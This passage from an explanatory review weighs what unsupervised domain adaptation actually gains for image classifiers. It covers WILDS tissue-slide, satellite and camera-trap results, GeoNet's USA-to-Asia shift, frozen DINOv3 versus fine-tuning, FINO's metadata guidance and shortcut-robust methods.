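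The same pictures can also show whether adaptation helped. Suppose the adapted model gets 160 right and the source-only model gets 146. The comparison should use the pictures that only one model gets right, since comparing the two models' separate intervals would leave the result in doubt. If only the adapted model is right on 22 pictures and only the source-only model is right on 8, the difference in accuracy is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12.

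A small sample is less suited to picking one model out of hundreds, because some models will do well on it by chance. Xiong and colleagues tried this with 5 to 25 labelled images for the brain scans and 1% to 5% of the target validation images for the other collections. The selected models averaged 74.8% with the smallest samples and 79.5% with the largest, compared with 78.2% for models selected by the best validator in hindsight. If an agency uses its labels to choose a model, it needs other labelled pictures to measure that model's accuracy.

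Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with labelled target images should train on them, since some labelled data is better than none. Training on the whole sample may well produce a better model, but the agency would not know how good it is or whether adaptation had made it worse. Holding back at least part of the sample for testing seems safer.

The sample provides very little information about accuracy on rare classes. If 1% of the pictures show an ocelot, 200 random pictures contain two on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. Even if they contain two and the model recognises both, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on ocelots runs from 16% to 100%.

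An expert can check the pictures that the model labelled "ocelot". Suppose there are 100 of these among 10,000. Checking them all shows how many of the labels are right, but not how many ocelots the model missed in the other 9,900 pictures. If the expert labels a random 100 of those and finds no ocelot, up to 3% of the 9,900 could still show ocelots, which would mean about 300 missed animals. To estimate the share of ocelots that the model finds to within ten percentage points, the expert needs about 60 labelled ocelots. If 1% of pictures show ocelots, that means labelling about 6,000 random pictures.

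## What adaptation gains across cameras, hospitals and countries

Researchers who introduce an adaptation method usually test it on sketches, renderings or digits, and they choose the settings and competing methods themselves. Studies that run many methods on the same real images, with the same network and tuning rules, give a more sober picture of what an agency or a hospital can expect.

### A new hospital, later satellite images and new cameras

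The 2021 extension of WILDS by Sagawa and colleagues, one of the broadest studies of this kind, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Three of the eight are image classification tasks: finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), recognising land use in satellite images taken after the training period, and identifying animals in photos from new cameras.

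The labelled data come from separate source, validation and target domains. For the tissue slides, three hospitals supply the labelled training images, a fourth supplies images for choosing settings, and a fifth supplies images for the final test. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings per method and dataset and kept the one that did best on the validation domains. For SwAV, they tuned only the fine-tuning stage. Choosing settings this way requires no target labels, but it requires labelled images from an additional domain.

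All the methods, including the source-only model, trained on strongly distorted images. On the tissue slides, the distortions raised the source-only model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because random colour changes resemble the differences between staining protocols. No adaptation method raised accuracy further by as much as the distortions had.

| Method | Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | Land use, later years (worst region) | Animals, new cameras (macro F1) | DomainNet, photo to sketch (accuracy) |
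|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 33.6 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 39.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 36.1 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 50.2 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| SwAV pre-training | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| Source-only model plus true labels for the extra images | – | 58.7 | 44.0 | – |

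On the tissue slides, SwAV almost closed the accuracy gap between hospitals, with 92.3% at the training hospitals and 91.4% at the new one. The source-only model fell from 90.6% to 82.0%. Part of SwAV's advantage may come from pre-training itself, because the tissue networks started from random weights and only SwAV's had learned from images before training on labels. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation was 7.4 points for the source-only model and 9.2 for DANN, but only about 2 for SwAV and Noisy Student. A hospital trains its model once, so the smaller spread matters nearly as much as the higher average.

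DANN, CORAL, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch all did worse than the source-only model at the new hospital, even with 600,030 unlabelled images from it. DANN scored almost 14 points below the source-only model.

On camera traps, no method beat the source-only model. The 819,120 unlabelled photographs contained useful information, even though they came from other cameras and showed none of the test sites. The same network reached 44.0 when Sagawa and colleagues trained it with the photographs' labels. This comparison slightly favours training with labels, because Sagawa and colleagues first removed 108,452 photographs of species absent from the labelled data. Identifying those photographs requires labels, so they stayed in the data for the adaptation methods.

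Sagawa and colleagues also tested a change of country, although the task was to predict a number, an area's wealth, from satellite images. The source-only model's predictions correlated at 0.49 with the true values in urban or rural areas, whichever it predicted worse. The adaptation methods, which used unlabelled images from the new countries, did worse, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.45.

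### The same code on photographs and sketches

To check whether bad implementations explained the poor results for so many methods, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same code on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. Every method except CORAL beat the source-only model there, FixMatch by 14 points. Their scores for DANN and FixMatch were close to or above those in earlier work.

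Tuning was more generous on DomainNet, where Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice and chose settings using target labels. This oracle selection tends to inflate the scores of methods with many settings. That inflation is unlikely to explain all of FixMatch's lead, since the source-only model was tuned in the same way.

The order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gains. A developer who relied on the DomainNet results would choose FixMatch and then lose 11 points at the new hospital. SwAV, which helped most at the hospital, ranked fourth of the six adaptation methods on sketches. A good result on sketches therefore shows that the code works and that the method can cope with a change of style, but it is poor evidence about which method to use on tissue slides and no evidence that any of them will help with camera traps.

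It is less clear why the order changes. FixMatch needs most of its confident early pseudo-labels to be correct, and photographs and sketches of the same object share outlines that a network pre-trained on ImageNet may already respond to. The tissue network had no such pre-training. New cameras also change the background, lighting and mix of species together, whereas going from photographs to sketches mostly changes the style. Sagawa and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so these explanations are guesses.

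### From the United States to Asia

When a classifier is used in another country, the objects themselves differ, whereas Office-Home and DomainNet vary only how people depict them. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) uses geotagged photographs from the United States and Asia for two tasks. GeoPlaces has 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and railway stations, and GeoImNet has 600 kinds of object.

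They split a picture x of class y into foreground objects f and background b. If the two are independent once the class is known, then

P(x, y) = P(b | y) · P(f | y) · P(y)

A change in P(b | y) is *context shift*, as when animals of the same kind stand in different habitats. A change in P(f | y) is *design shift*, as when castles or candles look different. A change in P(y) is a change in class frequencies; for example, the photographs from Asia show more monasteries and those from the United States show more baseball stadiums. The independence assumption is a simplification, since a candle on an altar differs from one on a birthday cake in both design and context. Still, the formula shows why the usual correction for label shift is inadequate here, as it requires P(b | y) and P(f | y) to stay the same.

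A ResNet-50 trained on American scenes classified 56.35% of American test pictures correctly and 36.27% of Asian ones. For objects, accuracy fell from 56.35% to 36.98%. (The matching American scores are a coincidence.) To see how much of the gap came from class frequencies, Kalluri and colleagues built a balanced version of the dataset with about 200 to 300 pictures per class, leaving out roughly a quarter of the classes.

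| American training pictures | Tested on USA | Tested on Asia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, original | 56.35% | 36.27% | 20.08 |
| Scenes, balanced | 55.52% | 42.6% | 12.92 |
| Objects, original | 56.35% | 36.98% | 19.37 |
| Objects, balanced | 52.72% | 37.3% | 15.42 |

For scenes, balancing removed about a third of the gap, mostly by raising accuracy on Asian pictures. For objects, it removed a fifth, mainly because accuracy on American pictures fell. Balancing also changed the number of pictures and the list of classes, so these fractions only approximate how much of the gap comes from label shift.

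The errors fit this account. Food classes such as bottled water and ice cream, which look much the same everywhere, lost the least accuracy. Animal classes lost a good deal, presumably because the animals' surroundings differ even though the animals hardly do. The network classified a kitchen as an art studio, and heat maps showed that it had relied on the background. In another picture it located an oil lamp correctly but classified it as a bouquet.

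Kalluri and colleagues then tried eight adaptation methods, with unlabelled training pictures from the target region.

| Target accuracy | Scenes, USA to Asia | Scenes, Asia to USA | Objects, USA to Asia | Objects, Asia to USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 36.3% | 21.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| DANN | 29.6% | 16.6% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| CDAN | 30.5% | 17.0% | 35.9% | 39.9% |
| Minimum class confusion | 30.1% | 17.2% | 35.7% | 39.9% |
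| Best of the eight methods | 34.7% | 17.8% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Trained on labelled target pictures | 49.6% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

The source-only model beat all eight methods in all four transfers. Minimum class confusion, which had the best average on Office-Home in Musgrave and colleagues' comparison, lost six points on scenes from Asia.

Two features of the experiment may have made adaptation look worse than it had to. Kalluri and colleagues took every setting from the original papers and did not tune the methods for the new data. Also, the Asian scene pictures used for testing came from an existing hand-labelled collection, while those used for training came from a Flickr search in several languages. A method that adapted to the Flickr pictures was therefore adapting to a somewhat different target from the one it was tested on. On the object pictures, which did not have this problem,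 the best methods roughly matched the source-only model instead of falling well below it, but they still did not improve on it.

Differences in class frequencies most likely caused the losses, since forcing features to match despite those differences produces errors. Kalluri and colleagues did not test the class-weighted version of DANN or run the methods on the balanced data, either of which could have shown how much of the losses this explains.

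A new country may also have classes of its own. In a third task, the United States and Asia shared 62 classes and each had 138 that the other lacked. The best of three methods designed for such cases reached 38.5% accuracy on the shared classes, compared with 70.7% for a network trained on target labels.

### Leaving a strong network alone

All of these results come from older networks, and larger pre-trained ones are much more accurate before any adaptation. In 2023, Kalluri and colleagues used American photographs to fine-tune CLIP and a network pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Accuracy on Asian photographs rose, but it stayed below what the same networks achieved after training on labelled Asian photographs.

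Fine-tuning such a network changes every weight to suit the labelled source images. The alternative is to freeze the feature extractor and train only a small classifier on top, again with source labels. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using a 306-million-parameter version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The small classifier had at most 2.7 million parameters.

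Their camera-trap test uses the same 48 cameras as WILDS and the same metric, macro F1. This time DANN and CORAL did have unlabelled pictures from the test data, so a lack of them can't explain poor results, as it could in 2021. The other two tests in the table use satellite images and microscope images of human cells. In the microscope test, the task is to find a protein's location, and the target images come from new laboratory plates.

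| Method | Camera traps (macro F1) | Satellite images (worst group) | Human cells (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv3 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on source labels | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO | 26.1 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| Further training without labels | 50.0 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| FINO | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

For the camera traps, the frozen network was eight points better than the fine-tuned one and almost thirteen better than DANN. It was also seven points better than the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained with 710,668 additional labelled photographs. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but an agency that can make only one improvement should probably improve the network.

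The likely reason is that DINOv3's features already worked across many kinds of scene, and fine-tuning on 243 cameras made them more specific to those cameras. Adding CORAL's alignment penalty lowered the score further. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the penalty, scored 43.4, and the score fell to 38.5, 33.0 and 24.6 as the penalty's weight rose to 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

Fine-tuning is sometimes better than freezing. On microscope images of cells, which look nothing like web photographs, the fine-tuned network scored ten points higher than the frozen one. Fine-tuning on source images can also work well at new cameras. Gardès and colleagues quote a score of 52.0 for AutoFT, a 2024 method that learns how to fine-tune without losing robustness. That is as good as the frozen DINOv3 and nearly as good as FINO, though the protocol was different.

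The satellite images are the best case for unsupervised domain adaptation in this study. DANN repaired some of the damage from fine-tuning, scoring 46.2 against 40.5, but two methods that use no target images did about as well. The frozen network scored 45.0, and Group DRO scored 46.4. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of source images has the highest loss, in this case images from particular years.

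The results for DANN and CORAL are each the best of three penalty weights, which if anything helps them. The choice of weight mattered a great deal, with DANN scoring 50.2, 30.5 or 39.2 on the cell images depending on it. But three weights are not many, and these two older methods were the only ones using target images that Gardès and colleagues compared. They left out Noisy Student and self-supervised training on target images, the two approaches that had worked at the new hospital in 2021.

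There is less recent evidence for hospitals. The study's fourth dataset takes both its training and test chest X-rays from one medical centre in Boston, so it does not measure a change of hospital. In a separate test, Gardès and colleagues adapted DINOv3 to the Boston X-rays and then trained the small classifier on labelled X-rays from Stanford. The AUC was 88.0%, compared with 87.0% for the frozen network without adaptation. This small gain required labels from the new hospital.

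Developers have taken the idea behind SwAV's success much further for tissue slides, pre-training networks on slides from many patients. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Histopathology Patch Embeddings* (2026) describes one such network, Prov-GigaPath, pre-trained on about 1.3 billion image patches from more than 170,000 slides. The paper nevertheless considers domain shift "not fully resolved".

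### Guiding the features with metadata

FINO, the method Gardès and colleagues propose, adapts the features using *metadata*, the information that already comes with a picture, such as the time or place. It does this without species labels or target images.

It continues DINO's training on the source images and adds one loss for each kind of metadata. For metadata with separate values, such as the region of a satellite image, FINO keeps a typical feature vector p_m, called a prototype, for every value m. An image x from region m has the loss

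L_meta = −log [ exp(φ(x) · p_m / τ) / Σ_n exp(φ(x) · p_n / τ) ]

where all vectors have length 1 and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar prototypes. Suppose there are three regions, the image's similarity to its own region's prototype is 0.6, and its similarities to the others are 0.4 and 0.1. With τ = 0.1 the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Moving the features closer to the right prototype lowers it further. After each step, the prototype itself moves slightly towards the features of the new image.

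For continuous metadata, a small network predicts the value from the features, and the loss is its squared error. FINO can represent the hour as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are close together.

Some metadata describe what a picture shows, and some describe how it was taken. FINO *encourages* the first kind by lowering the loss and *suppresses* the second by reversing the gradient before it reaches the feature extractor, as DANN does for the domain. For satellite images, Gardès and colleagues encouraged the region and suppressed the year. For camera traps, they suppressed only the time of day. After adaptation, they freeze the features and train the small classifier on source labels, so new pictures need no metadata.

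On satellite images, using the metadata added 4.9 points over further training without labels. Using the land-use labels to guide the features in the same stage made almost no difference, with scores of 48.3 or 48.5 depending on the method, compared with 48.4 without guidance. This fits the general pattern that training towards source labels can make features less useful elsewhere.

The gain depended on choosing the right metadata. Encouraging all 13 available fields at once gave a score of 48.4 on satellite images, the same as encouraging none. Gardès and colleagues used prior knowledge and labelled validation data from outside the training domains to decide which fields to encourage and which to suppress. An agency without such labels would have to rely on its own judgement.

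On camera traps the improvement over the frozen network was 1.5 points, and repeated runs of FINO had a standard deviation of 0.8. It is also doubtful that suppressing the time of day helped for the intended reason. When Gardès and colleagues instead encouraged every available field, the score was 52.7, practically the same as the 52.9 with time of day suppressed. Those fields include the identity of the camera, so that run pulled together pictures from the same camera, the opposite of what DANN is designed to do. Perhaps predicting almost any property of a photograph keeps the features from deteriorating during further training. Further training alone had lowered the score to 50.0.

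The choice of network mattered far more than the metadata. With SigLIP2 in place of DINOv3, the frozen network scored 11.3 on camera traps. FINO raised this to 21.4, a large relative improvement but still 30 points below a frozen DINOv3 and also below the ResNet-50 of 2021. Gardès and colleagues kept all their DINOv3 settings, which may not suit SigLIP2, so 11.3 probably understates what SigLIP2 can do. Even so, the results show that "use a large pre-trained network" is too vague as advice. Part of DINOv3's lead may also come from training on web pictures that resemble those from the test cameras.

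Gardès and colleagues tested their own method, and some of them had worked on DINOv3. They repeated the whole FINO procedure five to eight times on the camera, satellite and X-ray data and have published their code, which makes the results easier to check. The differences could still be smaller in an independent comparison that spent equal effort on each method. Trying FINO would be inexpensive for an agency, since the final camera-trap run took about 11 hours on one graphics processor.

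Ecologists can also fine-tune a model on labelled pictures from the region where they work. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) does this for British wildlife with freely available camera-trap models. It also cites a study that trained classifiers on 10 to 1,000 images per species from three continents and derived equations for estimating how many labelled images a given accuracy requires. An agency can use the equations to help decide whether it can afford the labelling.

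### When the source contains a shortcut

None of these tests isolates a shortcut, because new cameras and new countries change many things at once. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets in which a misleading attribute correlates with the label: the background in Waterbirds, gender in the CelebA portraits, and the colour of the digit in Coloured MNIST.

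Two labels and two values of the attribute make four groups of images. Kim and colleagues used the three larger groups as the source and the smallest as the target. They gave the methods few unlabelled target images: 56 for Waterbirds, 1,387 for CelebA and 2,998 for Coloured MNIST. They used a handful of labelled target images to choose the settings for every method.

| Target accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
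|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| MCD | 59.0% | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| The same, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with labelled target images | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD) trains two classifiers and changes the features until the classifiers' predictions agree on the target images. It was the best of the nine earlier adaptation methods on Waterbirds, ten points above the source-only model. On CelebA, all nine were worse than the source-only model, DANN by 12 points. On Coloured MNIST, all nine got at least 95% of the images wrong.

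A shortage of target images can't fully explain these failures. Kim and colleagues also tested several of the methods on ordinary digit datasets with only ten unlabelled target images per class, 100 in all. CORAL still beat the source-only model in all three transfers, and it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.4% from MNIST to USPS. The methods failed on CelebA and Coloured MNIST even though those datasets had many times as many target images.

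The target in this test is a single group, so all its images have the same correct label, which is an extreme case of label shift. If a quarter of the source images had that label, a model with perfect alignment and no source errors could reach at most 25% accuracy on the target. The losses in the table therefore reflect changed class frequencies as well as the shortcut, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Few agencies will meet a target with only one class.

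Kim and colleagues' own method starts from ten random samples of the source data. It trains a simple classifier on each, using features from one shared network, and labels a target image x with a weighted average of their predictions p_k(x). It then trains the final classifier f against the least favourable weights β_k and the least favourable small change to the features:

min over f, max over β and z′: ℓ( f(z′), Σ β_k p_k(x) )

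where z′ must stay close to the features of x, and the weights must stay close to equal. Suppose f gives a bird an 80% probability of being a waterbird, and two source classifiers give 90% and 30%. Equal weights would make the training label 60%. The maximisation shifts weight to the classifier that disagrees more with f, so the label drops below 60% and f becomes less sure. If some of the random samples happen to contain more birds on unusual backgrounds, their classifiers will lean less on the background, and this procedure gives them a say.

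The rise from 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds is a large gain, but target accuracy alone cannot show that the model now relies on the bird. A classifier that gave every image the target's label would score 100% on this test. Accuracy on the other three groups is also needed to rule out a partial shift towards that label. The Coloured MNIST result is consistent with using labels that come from source classifiers. If colour predicts the label so well that all ten classifiers rely on it, no weighting of their predictions recovers the digit. Group DRO reached 73.1% there with labelled target images, which shows that the images contained the information needed to do better.

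### Where adaptation still gains

Adaptation worked best on the digit collections in the same study. With 100 unlabelled target images per class, MCD raised accuracy from 60.4% to 96.1% between USPS and MNIST, and from 59.6% to 79.1% between house numbers and MNIST. DANN also improved accuracy in all three transfers. With ten images per class, DANN's average gain nearly vanished, and its accuracy from USPS to MNIST fell to 51.1%, nine points below the source-only model. The classes in these tests were balanced by design and the digits kept their shapes, but the American and Asian photographs meet neither condition.

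Most other recent results in favour of adaptation come from the familiar object collections. *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses Office-31, Office-Home, DomainNet-126 and VisDA. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Office-Home, VisDA and PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey of methods built on CLIP and similar models, compares them on Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet. The gains on these collections are real, and a company that wants to recognise its products in drawings could reasonably expect similar gains, but Sagawa and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to expect them on tissue slides or camera-trap photographs.

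The networks differ too. In 2026, Qi and colleagues' diffusion method improved on earlier methods by up to 1.6 points, with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 as the final classifier. Using the same network as earlier papers makes the comparison between methods fair. But a gain over a source-only ResNet-50 may disappear when the baseline is a frozen current-generation network. For camera traps, those two baselines differed by 19 points.
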